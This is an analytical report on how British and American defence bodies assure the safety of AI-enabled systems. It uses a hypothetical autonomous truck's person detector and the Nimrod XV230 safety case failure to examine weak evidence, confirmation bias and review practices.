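The MOD's directive on AI, JSP 936, covers defence projects that include AI, apart from low-risk office tools and similar products. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. The ministry's own staff are responsible for meeting these requirements, and they must require the same level of confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in AI developed in-house. The main compulsory work for a learned component looks much like a list of tasks.

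| Subject | What the project must do | Possible version for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Find the hazards that AI introduces, including failures in the data, and report new ones to the system's safety engineers | Report that mislabelled pictures could teach the detector to ignore crouching people |
| Operating context | State it in the requirements, including how the training and test data are distributed | Specify the share of pictures taken in low sun |
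| Data | Produce separate training, test and verification sets and record where all data came from | Keep a log of which base, camera and date each picture came from |
| Verification | Test across the operational design domain, at its boundaries and in realistic edge cases | Run trials just before dusk, at 30 kilometres an hour |
| Unexpected conditions | Demonstrate safe behaviour outside the domain | Show that the truck stops when snow covers the track |
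| Changes | Test old and new behaviour after an update | Recheck standing people after retraining on crouching ones |
| Service | Monitor the surroundings and the component's performance | Check whether summer grass has grown taller than in the trials |

The most unusual requirement covers behaviour that engineers cannot break down into low-level software requirements. The project must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the original intent, because neither is enough alone. Suppose 2 per cent of the truck's training pictures show crouching people. A network that missed all of these people could still be right on 98 per cent of the pictures, so training for overall accuracy might leave the fault in place even though the data included the right examples. The developer could add more such pictures or penalise those misses more heavily during training, and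 would then have to show that the change worked.

The MOD requires three separate data sets, the third for a separate verification team, but it only recommends maintaining them independently and, where possible, collecting the verification data separately. A developer could therefore meet the requirement by photographing people on one base in June and dividing the pictures into three sets. The MOD advises checking that such subsets share the characteristics of the original collection, but that check would not reveal that all three lack pictures of people in winter clothing.

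Some of the reasoning that AMLAS requires is also only recommended. Projects "should" support their arguments that verification was sufficient with evidence, including measures of how well the tests covered the domain, and "should" justify their algorithm design choices. A project could omit both and still comply with the compulsory clauses on verification and design, although a safety assessor might reject its case.

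A project that cannot comply with a compulsory clause may tailor it after assessing and managing the added risk. In its cover note, the MOD calls the directive in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools that support it are still in development. Teams that fall short should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

### From the directive to the safety case

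The directive requires projects to analyse any safety risks particular to the AI and include them in the safety cases and risk assessments for the wider system. Where appropriate, projects must also demonstrate that the system complies with Defence Standard 00-056 and the software with its companion, 00-055. When tracing fails, the notes to 00-056 call for alternative arguments, and the developer can draw on the demonstration that the algorithm and data meet the requirement's intent to make them.

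The truck's hazard analysis might show that the detector often misses people when the sun is low. The developer would pass this to the system's safety engineers, who might require the truck to stop when a light sensor detects glare. The detector's team would then verify performance up to the glare limit, and the system team would test the stop. The safety case would explain why the two results together show that the hazard is controlled. Evidence from one task would support a claim about the whole truck, which a completed checklist would not do by itself.

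The MOD also lets a project try to show that the AI is at least as safe as the technology or human decision-maker it replaces. This test can be stricter than the original safety target. If human drivers on the base hit one person in every 200,000 encounters, a truck that just met its limit of one in 100,000 would hit people twice as often as the drivers it replaced.

Risk owners, the officials responsible for particular risks, must judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the AI's life. The directive requires confidence to match how heavily users rely on the system, but gives no scale of dependability. The ministry considers it neither possible nor appropriate to prescribe how projects should resolve the differences between assuring AI and assuring traditional software. It calls the resulting uncertainty "assurance risk" and forbids the use of AI where that risk is too great. MIL-STD-882E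 has no equivalent ban. Under that standard, the missing work is recorded as a risk, which an official may accept. But the British ban also depends on an official's judgement, since the directive does not define "too great".

A separate ethical review determines how senior the approving official must be. The organisation running a project can approve it if the ethical risk is minor or moderate. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating is based on the risk that remains after mitigation, so a developer who overestimates how well the truck's scanner works could also send the project to an official who is too junior.

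### Military aircraft

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, has explained its expectations in more detail. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, dated 10 October 2025, covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The notice took effect immediately but is guidance, so the existing regulations remain the binding rules.

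According to the notice, AI differs from traditional software mainly in its low-level requirements and their verification, and the resulting risks may be hard to quantify. The Military Aviation Authority says it "is not currently possible to be prescriptive" about resolving these problems without architectural mitigation, meaning a system design that limits what the AI can do. The regulator does not think a fixed set of tasks can yet make up for the missing requirements on its own.

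Its preferred remedy is close to the one Nagy and Sivapragasam recommended to the US Navy. Designers should reduce the criticality of the AI as far as practicable, for example by adding safety monitors built with traditional techniques. Early projects should train the model with a suitable method, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality data sets, and then keep it fixed in service. A component that keeps adapting would cause significant certification problems, and on an uncrewed aircraft it might need manual overrides or a kill switch.

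Suppose the base replaced the truck with a supply drone whose learned component chose landing spots. A conventional program could reject any spot outside a fenced area, much as the scanner stops the truck for people the detector misses. The safety case would then rest partly on the fence and the program, which engineers can analyse with familiar methods. It would still have to cover the chance that someone had entered the fenced area.

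For certified aircraft, applicants should agree their approach with the regulator through a formal review item. The Military Aviation Authority's notice lists AMLAS as guidance they may consider but does not require it. It also lists European civil guidance, objectives from the Safety-Critical Systems Club and the machine learning process standard that two civil aviation bodies are developing. An applicant could therefore take development tasks from a process standard and use an AMLAS pattern to explain what the results support.

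The regulator also warns that testing cannot verify correct performance in every foreseeable condition and is "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". This is compatible with the ministry's guidance on argument diagrams, which ranks the developer's process among the weakest kinds of support for a claim. A careful process is weak evidence of how often the drone will choose a dangerous landing spot, and trials are better evidence of that. But trials cannot cover every condition, and a sound process gives some reason to expect fewer faults in the untested ones. The notice says that the safety case should acknowledge the uncertainty in any attempt to quantify the risk, and that operators are expected to keep watching for counter-evidence in service.

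### The problem of deciding what is enough

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined how projects can put JSP 936 into practice. They reviewed the directive's requirements and identified eight areas of difficulty, the first being whether evidence and argument are adequate. The others include managing evidence, human interaction with AI and ethics, according to PulseAugur's summary of the report, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow concluded that the directive provides a foundation for governance, but that applying it well will require better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Because they worked from the directive's text, their findings are better evidence of where projects are likely to struggle than of how often they do.

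The truck example shows why adequacy is hard to settle. Given the same trials of people lying down, one risk owner could accept the detector on its observed miss rate, while another could reject it on the upper limit. Both could be following the directive faithfully, and a developer who worked with both could not know in advance how many trials to pay for.

Newer guidance includes an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence AI Centre. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook follows a system through its lifecycle and indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it. *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) records that each of the ministry's component organisations has nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. This makes it clearer who must answer for a decision, but the officer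 still needs competent assessors. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, which summarises research based on interviews and focus groups, reports limits on both the supply of and demand for assurance services.

Contracts are another weak point. In *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, the American think tank CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into service as its surroundings change. JSP 936 requires monitoring and continued assurance after modifications, but according to CSIS, contracts do not yet set out these duties in concrete terms. If the truck's contract does not cover retraining, the base could discover in October that the detector struggles with fallen leaves, and then have to negotiate who pays for new pictures and trials.

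Companies can fill some of these gaps themselves. UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026), the programme entry for an April conference talk by Rajiv Murali of Thales UK, outlines a framework for learned components used with naval cameras and similar sensors. The framework aligns with AMLAS and applies stricter assurance as human control decreases, from systems in which a person approves each action to systems that a person only supervises, and beyond. The American software control categories follow the same principle, so Thales has in effect combined a British argument method with graded rigour.

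The framework also uses STPA to find hazards from malfunctions, such as a frozen camera on the truck, and SOTIF to find hazards that arise when a system works as designed but in unsuitable surroundings, such as long grass. Health monitors, watchdog programs and fault-tolerant design provide further protection. The programme entry does not report how well these features performed, so although it shows that a defence company considers AMLAS usable, it does not show that the framework made a naval system safer.

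### An American framework based on claims

Researchers from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University have proposed something close to a British safety case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) begins with the same claim for every system, that while it operates within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle.

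The work has three phases. To prepare, the developer describes the system and its mission, divides the main claim into smaller ones, decides what evidence each needs and writes an assurance plan. To establish assurance, the developer repeatedly assesses and improves the system until the appropriate stakeholders accept the case for the main claim. To maintain assurance, the operators monitor the system in service, control changes to it, and reassess it regularly and when it changes substantially or they find new risks. Acceptance lasts only while the system stays within its scope and its risks remain acceptable.

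Kapusta and colleagues take their definitions of hazard, mishap and risk from MIL-STD-882E but widen "harm" to include damage to society and to the mission. A truck that never hit anyone but stopped for every bush could therefore pass a safety case but fail an assurance case that uses this broader definition of harm.

Kapusta and colleagues think the main benefit of a single argument is that it would bring together specialists who now work separately. A safety board might confirm that the truck's brakes are reliable while a security team checks its network for known weaknesses. Perhaps neither would ask whether a patterned jacket could make the detector overlook the person wearing it. If both had to support the claim that the truck stops for people, even when an enemy tries to deceive it, someone would have to produce evidence about the jacket. Kapusta and colleagues also expect developers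 to reuse existing records, so a hazard analysis already done under MIL-STD-882E could support part of the argument.

The framework is a non-binding proposal in a research paper that the department cleared for publication, and it is not meant to replace any existing process. It sets no acceptable level of risk or performance and leaves the choice of methods to developers and their organisations. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that it would need more detail and a closer fit with existing policy before programs could apply it.

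The framework leaves open who judges the argument. It calls for the system's developers to establish the criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence, but it assigns no specific roles for review. The truck's developer could propose the observed miss rate as the criterion, and reviewers who agreed to it early might find it awkward to object later. A program could avoid this by having independent assessors approve the criteria before testing starts.

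### What the Pentagon's testing guidebook recommends

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives government testers more detailed advice on testing a system that is still in development. It is guidance, but it also explains binding policies. One of these, the department's instruction on models and simulations, requires verification, validation and accreditation of a trained model and of the data used to develop and assess it. Accreditation is an official's approval for a specific use, so the truck's detector and its data would both need approval.

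The guidebook distinguishes verifying data, which means checking that it is fit for training and testing a model, with correct labels, enough variety and no tampering, from validating it, which means checking that it suits the mission. A large, accurately labelled dataset of city pedestrians could pass verification for the truck but fail validation, because soldiers on the base wear camouflage and sometimes lie in the grass.

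The US Department of Defense also wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Testers traditionally choose points across the range of conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them, which is not always true of a learned component. The truck's detector might find people reliably with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon and again at 20 degrees, yet fail at 14 because of how shadows fall across the track. The guidebook therefore recommends adversarial searches, in which each test result determines the next test. Such a search might find the failure at 14 degrees, but it could not prove that there are no others.

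Test teams should also check that the developer is optimizing for the right goal. If a contract rewards the developer only for a chemical detector's ability to catch attacks, training may produce a detector with too many false alarms for troops to use.

The guidebook, like the British aviation regulator, discusses surrounding a learned component with other safeguards. In runtime assurance, a decision module continuously checks whether the learned model is reliable and switches to a simpler, more dependable model if the check fails. The guidebook warns that this makes testing harder, because testers have to show that the module detects when the learned model is unreliable, the switch happens in time, the simpler model can do the job and the parts do not interact dangerously.

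The first of these could require a lot of testing for the truck. Suppose the detector misses one person in 100, and the developer claims that a decision module recognises nine out of ten of those misses. If the claim is true, unrecognised misses fall to one in 1,000. But testers can check the claim only on approaches in which the detector fails, and they would need about 10,000 ordinary approaches to collect 100 failures. They could use mud or glare to cause failures, but would then have to argue that these resemble failures in service.

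The guidebook's "assurance package" can include evidence from sources other than tests, such as simulation, mathematical proof and, for some stakeholders, the process the developer followed. For safety engineering, however, the guidebook refers readers to MIL-STD-882E. An American program can therefore collect better evidence about its learned component, but its formal record of software risk still depends on the standard's older tasks.

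### The order to move faster

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered it to adopt AI faster. His memorandum treated testing and certification as possible obstacles to fielding and allowed waivers of requirements not set by statute. It did not repeal MIL-STD-882E or the testing instructions, but these are departmental rules, so a waiver could in principle cover them. The law requires the independent technical risk assessments described in the testing guidebook, so those would be harder to set aside.

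If an official waived the code analysis for the truck without a scanner, the program could save time, but it might no longer have an incomplete task to record as a High risk. The users' representative might then lose an opportunity to object. A careful program could still assess the hazard as High on other grounds.

The ordinary rules, including MIL-STD-882E, remained in use after the order. In June 2026, Lugo and Davis still treated two departmental instructions as the basis for testing on the software acquisition pathway, and supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office as the source of the AI-specific measures.

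Faster updates also make the reasoning behind test results more important. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that test evidence comes from one version of a system under particular conditions, and that an argument has to connect it to the system in the field. If the truck's developer replaced the detector every month, the 700 approaches with people lying down would have been run on a version no longer in use. After each update, the developer would have to repeat them or explain why the old results still applied.

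## How can an argument pass with weak evidence, and what prevents it?

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire during a mission over Afghanistan and exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. It had just refuelled in flight, and escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage. Britain already required safety cases for military aircraft. The Nimrod's safety case listed the fire hazard from that duct, but the Ministry of Defence's project team had classed the risk as tolerable.

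*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry, concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss.

### What the reviewers accepted

Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, whose predecessors built the aircraft, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the fire hazard from the duct.

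At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and wrongly rated hazard H73 as tolerable. After the review appeared, BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised.

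The safety case also contained false statements about the aircraft, several of which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists.

| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the area around the duct | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews used it routinely throughout flight |
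| Insulation keeps the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling will leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight by 2006 |

Aircrew or mechanics could have corrected most of these. But nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed, according to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

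The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The Military Aviation Authority adds that quite possibly no part of XV230 failed. The fuel most likely came from a valve close to a duct, and both worked as designed, so checking each part against its specification would not have revealed the danger.

Haddon-Cave still recommended that the ministry keep safety cases. He wanted its own staff to write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

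### A claim that goes beyond the trials

Weak evidence can pass without anyone lying. Suppose the truck's scanner does miss one in ten of the people whom the detector misses, so the detector's limit tightens to one miss in 10,000 encounters. The developer puts the new limit in the safety case but keeps the old evidence, which is 3,000 independent trials without a miss.

At 95 per cent confidence, those trials support a claim of only about one miss in 1,000, ten times weaker than the developer's claim. A detector that misses much more often than one time in 10,000 could easily produce the same result.

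| True miss rate | Chance of no misses in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

If the true rate is one in 1,000 and the scanner catches nine in ten of the people missed, the truck will hit one person in 10,000 encounters, ten times its limit of one in 100,000.

A diagram of the argument could look complete all the same.

| Element | Content |
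|---|---|
| Goal | The detector misses fewer than one person in 10,000 encounters |
| Context | The tracks of one base, in daylight, at up to 30 kilometres an hour |
| Strategy | Argue from the results of live trials |
| Supporting goal | The detector found the person in every trial |
| Solution | Trial report: 3,000 independent trials, no misses |

The supporting goal is true and the trial report is accurate, so a reviewer who checks each box will find nothing wrong. The fault is in the line connecting the supporting goal to the top goal, because no box includes the claim that 3,000 trials are enough. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose list of common traps the Military Aviation Authority reproduces, warned that complex, colourful diagrams can dazzle people into overconfidence.

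The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble conditions in service. Suppose everyone in the trials stood or walked, but 2 per cent of the people on the base's tracks are lying down, usually to repair something, and the detector misses half of them. It will then miss at least one person in 100, however well it did in the trials. Another 27,000 trials with standing people would appear to prove the claim of one in 10,000, even though none of them tested the detector on a person lying down.

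Unrepresentative trials would also undermine other parts of the safety case. If the engineers measured the scanner in the same trials, its figure of one in ten is also unreliable for people lying down. If they used the results to choose between two versions of the detector, they may have picked the worse one. The truck's speed limit may also be wrong if they based it on how early the detector reported people who were standing.

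### Looking for evidence that agrees

The best-known objection to safety cases is that they are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to overlook the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) argued that the bias leads to incorrect safety cases, and that reviewers have the same bias as the writers. She expected individual arguments to work less well than prescriptive rules based on past experience unless someone found a way to counter the bias.

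The truck's developer could go wrong this way without being dishonest. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000. It has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a miss. But suppose the team makes a small adjustment after each failure, runs a new set of 3,000 trials and reports only the first set without a miss. Even if none of the adjustments helps, the team has a 40 per cent chance of getting such a set within ten attempts. The engineers might sincerely believe they had fixed the detector.

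Leveson also argued that a required process avoids confirmation bias because the developer doesn't select what to show the regulator. This is only partly true of MIL-STD-882E, because its users still choose which modules to examine and which conditions to test, and they judge how much control the software has. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aviation designs would not be just as prone to the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three researchers with links to the York group, reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that developers write them only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

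The usual remedy is to make authors look for defeaters, the reasons for doubt that Adelard's templates also list. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) has the author look for challenges after writing each level of the argument, before adding the next. A rebuttal is a challenge that supports the opposite conclusion. An undercutting challenge attacks the connection between the support and the conclusion, and it can succeed even if the conclusion is true.

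| What the defeater attacks | Example for the truck | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | A driver saw the detector miss a mechanic lying beside a trailer | Reproduce the miss and find its cause |
| The inference | 3,000 trials are too few to support a rate of one in 10,000 | Run more trials or weaken the claim |
| The evidence | Everyone in the trials wore an orange vest, which people on the base rarely do | Repeat the trials in ordinary uniform |

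Looking for challenges early helps because the design can still change. A developer who thinks of the mechanic before building the truck could mount the scanner lower, but one who thinks of him a week before delivery will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss the problem.

However, people who believe their system is safe may write only defeaters that they can easily answer. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Hawkins illustrates his method on an insulin pump, but the example does not measure whether the method helps authors find more faults. Authors can get some help from lists of doubts that other people have raised, such as the classification in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025).

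Another limit is that defeaters help only if somebody has to answer them before the system enters or stays in service. In November 2004, while work on the Nimrod safety case was still under way, a hot-air duct ruptured on another of the aircraft, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The rupture was a defeater that nobody had to imagine, yet the safety case still did not deal with the danger.

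### Authors who decide how much is enough

In most safety cases, the author proposes how much evidence to provide. AMLAS, for instance, sets no pass marks. If one truck runs all the trials and each takes five minutes, 3,000 trials take 250 hours, or about six weeks of eight-hour working days, and the 30,000 that the claim needs would take more than a year. A developer with a deadline therefore has a reason to decide that 3,000 are enough.

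A minimum evidence level would take that decision away from the author. For example, the contract could forbid anyone to claim a miss rate from trials unless the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is below that rate. The truck's developer would then have to run 30,000 trials without a miss, or claim one in 1,000 and ask the system engineers to make the truck safe in another way, such as fencing the tracks or improving the scanner.

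The rule can reject a good detector. A detector that misses one person in 20,000 is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a miss. A fair rule would therefore allow some misses in return for more trials, such as one miss in about 47,000 trials. The rule would also reward easy trials. A developer who needs 30,000 trials quickly will prefer to test with people standing on a dry track, so the contract would have to specify the mix of conditions as well as the number of trials.

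Developers may reply that careful development should reduce the number of trials needed. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the American research institute SRI, describes a mathematical result that supports this for conventional software. If good engineering gives 90 per cent confidence that a system has no faults, and the system then completes *m* uses without failure, one can be reasonably confident that it will complete another 10*m* without failure. Without that earlier confidence, one can barely expect it to complete another *m*.

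The truck's developer cannot use this to make 3,000 trials count as 30,000. A detector with no faults would never miss anyone, and nobody can be 90 per cent confident of that for a large neural network. If the developer knows nothing about the detector beforehand and treats every miss rate as equally likely, 3,000 clean trials give only a 50 per cent chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean. The scanner's short program is a much better candidate for the tenfold gain because a person can read and check it.

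A minimum level also cannot replace judgement about what counts as evidence. A rule against signing off open hazards would have stopped the Nimrod handover in 2004, but the project team could then have satisfied the rule by rating hazard H73 as tolerable, as it eventually did. The rule would also have to specify what evidence can close a hazard and who may decide.

### Reasons that do not support the conclusion

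Some arguments fail because their evidence, however good, is irrelevant to the claim. To find out how common this is, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for public safety arguments in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They found eight and picked three that non-specialists could follow. Two of the researchers read each one separately, marked any faulty reasoning and then agreed on a final list.

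| Safety argument | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European air traffic as a single system | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common fault in the first argument was using the wrong reasons. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the training designed for flight crews was valid. Three of the four reasons given for it were only that somebody had specified part of the training, which doesn't show that the training was any good. The truck's developer would make the same mistake by citing a document that requires realistic trials as evidence that the trials were realistic.

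In the air traffic argument, the authors reasoned that the whole airspace would be safe if each region was, without considering aircraft that cross between regions. Likewise, a truck with a good detector and a good scanner is not safe if both miss the same people.

Greenwell and colleagues combined their findings with five general lists of fallacies to produce a list of 33 for safety engineers. A reviewer using the list could catch the truck's problem under any of three entries: samples that are too small, samples that do not represent the real population, and ignoring counter-evidence. The study covered only three arguments, which were not a random sample, so it shows that specialists can publish faulty arguments but not how often they do. Two of the arguments were preliminary, and the researchers assessed the reasoning rather than the safety of the systems.

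Arguments about self-driving vehicles have similar problems. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) describe faults they had found in numerous safety cases. In *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez point out that arguments based on following a required process also cannot ensure that the evidence is sufficient for the claim.

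Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, who also worked on Adelard's templates, developed a method called Assurance 2.0 that makes these gaps harder to hide. People have to judge how strongly the evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the argument, but every step above that should be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be too. If a step depends on another reason, the author has to write it down as a claim.

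For the truck, the author could no longer draw a line from "no misses in 3,000 trials" to "fewer than one miss in 10,000 encounters". The step would need at least two more claims:

- The trials represent the encounters that the truck will have in service.
- In such trials, 3,000 without a miss are enough to support a rate below one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

Anyone who can do the calculation will see that the claim about 3,000 trials is false. The author has to correct the rate to one in 1,000, which invalidates the calculation for the whole truck, so the system engineers have to revisit the problem. The trials would support the corrected rate only with 95 per cent confidence, and the author should include that level in the claim.

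Assurance 2.0 offers less protection against weak evidence for the claim that the trials were representative. An author can support that claim with a page of vague description, and the argument will still be deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby address this with defeaters, which are doubts about the argument. The author records each doubt and either refutes it, changes the argument, or accepts it as too small to matter. Deciding which doubts are too small takes judgment, so the method depends on the people who apply it. A strictly logical layout could also make a weak premise look more solid than it is.

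### Scores that conceal a gap

An official with hundreds of claims to consider might want a single number for how far to trust the whole argument. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one, usually by combining experts' scores for each piece of evidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of these techniques for NASA. They reworked the published examples with different inputs and got implausible answers for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that did not suit the test.

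Six techniques could let strong evidence for some claims hide missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. In one, reviewers score how sufficient and how insufficient each piece of evidence is, partly to counter confirmation bias. Graydon and Holloway applied this technique to an imaginary system with 21 hazards, then replaced good evidence about one hazard with very poor evidence.

| Version of the argument | Calculated sufficiency of the safety claim |
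|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard | 0.765 |
| Good evidence for all hazards, but a poor operating record | 0.777 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard, with 19 of the others counted as a single hazard | 0.079 |

The technique still rated the argument as acceptable when the evidence for one hazard became much weaker, because the score barely changed. The rating became unacceptable when the analysts merged 19 well-controlled hazards into one, although the system and the evidence were the same. A developer could improve such a score by splitting hazards that are easy to control into smaller ones.

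Another technique gave 90 per cent confidence in a system's safety if the reviewer was almost certain that the engineers had found all the hazards, and still gave 86 per cent if the reviewer was almost certain that they had not. A questionnaire for judging hazard logs could rate the work of two hopelessly incompetent engineers very highly, because one of its questions was whether information about their competence existed.

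These examples do not prove that every technique is worse than unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique might be accurate in most cases, but say its supporters need to show this with experiments or historical records. The evidence they found was mainly one experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 experts. They also warn that readers may trust a precise-looking number more than a written judgement, even when the number is no better supported.

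The 95 per cent in the truck's calculation describes one measurement under assumptions that a reviewer can check, whereas a score of 0.77 for a whole safety case mixes trial results with opinions about staff, tools and documents.

Hawkins recommends written confidence arguments instead of a score, and keeps them separate from the argument about risk. The risk argument includes only what directly affects the hazard. For the truck, it would be that the detector reports people, the scanner catches most of the people the detector misses, and the brakes stop the truck in time. A marker on the link between the trials and the miss rate would point to a separate confidence argument covering why 3,000 trials are enough, how the team chose the conditions and who checked the results.

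Separating the confidence argument from the risk argument makes the risk argument shorter and puts the question of sample size in the confidence argument. It also keeps evidence of good staff training from distracting readers from a missing safeguard. But Hawkins recommends confidence arguments only where somebody needs to demonstrate confidence. An author who sees nothing doubtful about 3,000 trials may not write one, and a reviewer short of time may read only the risk argument. A contract could reduce the danger by requiring a confidence argument for every numerical claim on which a life depends.

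### Reviewers who cannot or will not object

Each of these remedies depends on someone reading the result critically. Kelly observed that a safety case system needs people who can criticise arguments as well as people who can write them, and that organisations often overlook the need for critics. Leveson thought that requiring such expertise was impractical for American regulators. Learned components require reviewers to know more. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, propose using software to find some faults because manual review requires expensive expertise. A program could compare the number of trials with the claimed miss rate, but that check would not reveal that the base's mechanics lie on the ground.

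Independence does not guarantee a proper review. QinetiQ was advising the ministry, not the manufacturer, BAE Systems, so it had no need to defend BAE's work. Its review failed because it sent a poorly briefed person to the main meeting, asked no searching questions and did not read the reports. Haddon-Cave said the handover took place during a PowerPoint session.

Even careful reviewers miss many faults. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, the two reviewers of the argument about vertical distances between aircraft had only 4 of the 29 faults in common, partly because one of them stopped marking a repeated mistake. In the air traffic argument, one marked 10 faults and the other 8, again with only 4 in common, which makes 14 different faults. A standard way of estimating a total from two overlapping counts (10 × 8 / 4) suggests that there were about 20, so the pair may have missed about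 six. The estimate is rough because it assumes that all the faults were equally easy to spot, but it is still a good reason to use more than one reviewer.

In the discussion with Leveson, Matthew Squair (2014) said he would have more faith in safety cases if they had to survive "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and still more if their authors had to argue that the system was unsafe. A program could do this by giving a separate team the truck, 200 trials and instructions to make the detector miss someone. If the detector misses half of the people lying down, the team would almost certainly see a miss within the first ten trials that included one. The result would not give the miss rate in service, but it would refute the developer's claim with far less testing than another 27,000 ordinary trials.

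Such a team needs the full trial log as well as the diagram, and its findings must go to an official who can stop the truck from entering service. It should also include people who work on the base, such as the truck's mechanics, who know where they lie down to work, just as Nimrod crews knew that the hot-air duct ran throughout flight.

### Doubts that remain with learned components

Independent challenge works best when the challengers can guess where the danger is, which is hard with a learned component. Rushby mentions hearing of a set of driving scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents and the other half required 5,287. If the truck's encounters were as varied, 3,000 trials of a different scenario each would leave more than 2,300 scenarios untested. Repeating the 26 common cases thousands of times instead would teach the developer almost nothing about the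 rest.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine what causes uncertainty in assurance arguments for autonomous systems that use AI. They recommend causal models, which set out how conditions in the environment affect one another and the system. These models should help engineers plan tests and make more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent.

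A causal model of the truck might show that rain puts drops on the camera lens, weakens the scanner's signal and makes mechanics shelter under parked vehicles. Specialists who each considered only one of these effects might think it manageable. Because the model would show that the effects happen together, the developer could no longer treat the scanner's misses as independent of the detector's and would know to run trials with people under vehicles in the rain.

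The model will contain only the causes that somebody thought of. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will always remain because the systems and their surroundings are complex, and they recommend revising the argument repeatedly so that readers can see how strong its claims are. For the truck, the first version of the safety case might claim one miss in 1,000, allow driving only in dry weather and list people under vehicles as an unresolved doubt. The developer could relax those limits as new trial results came in, and would have to tighten them if a driver reported a miss that the model had not predicted.

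## Is there evidence that either approach makes systems safer?

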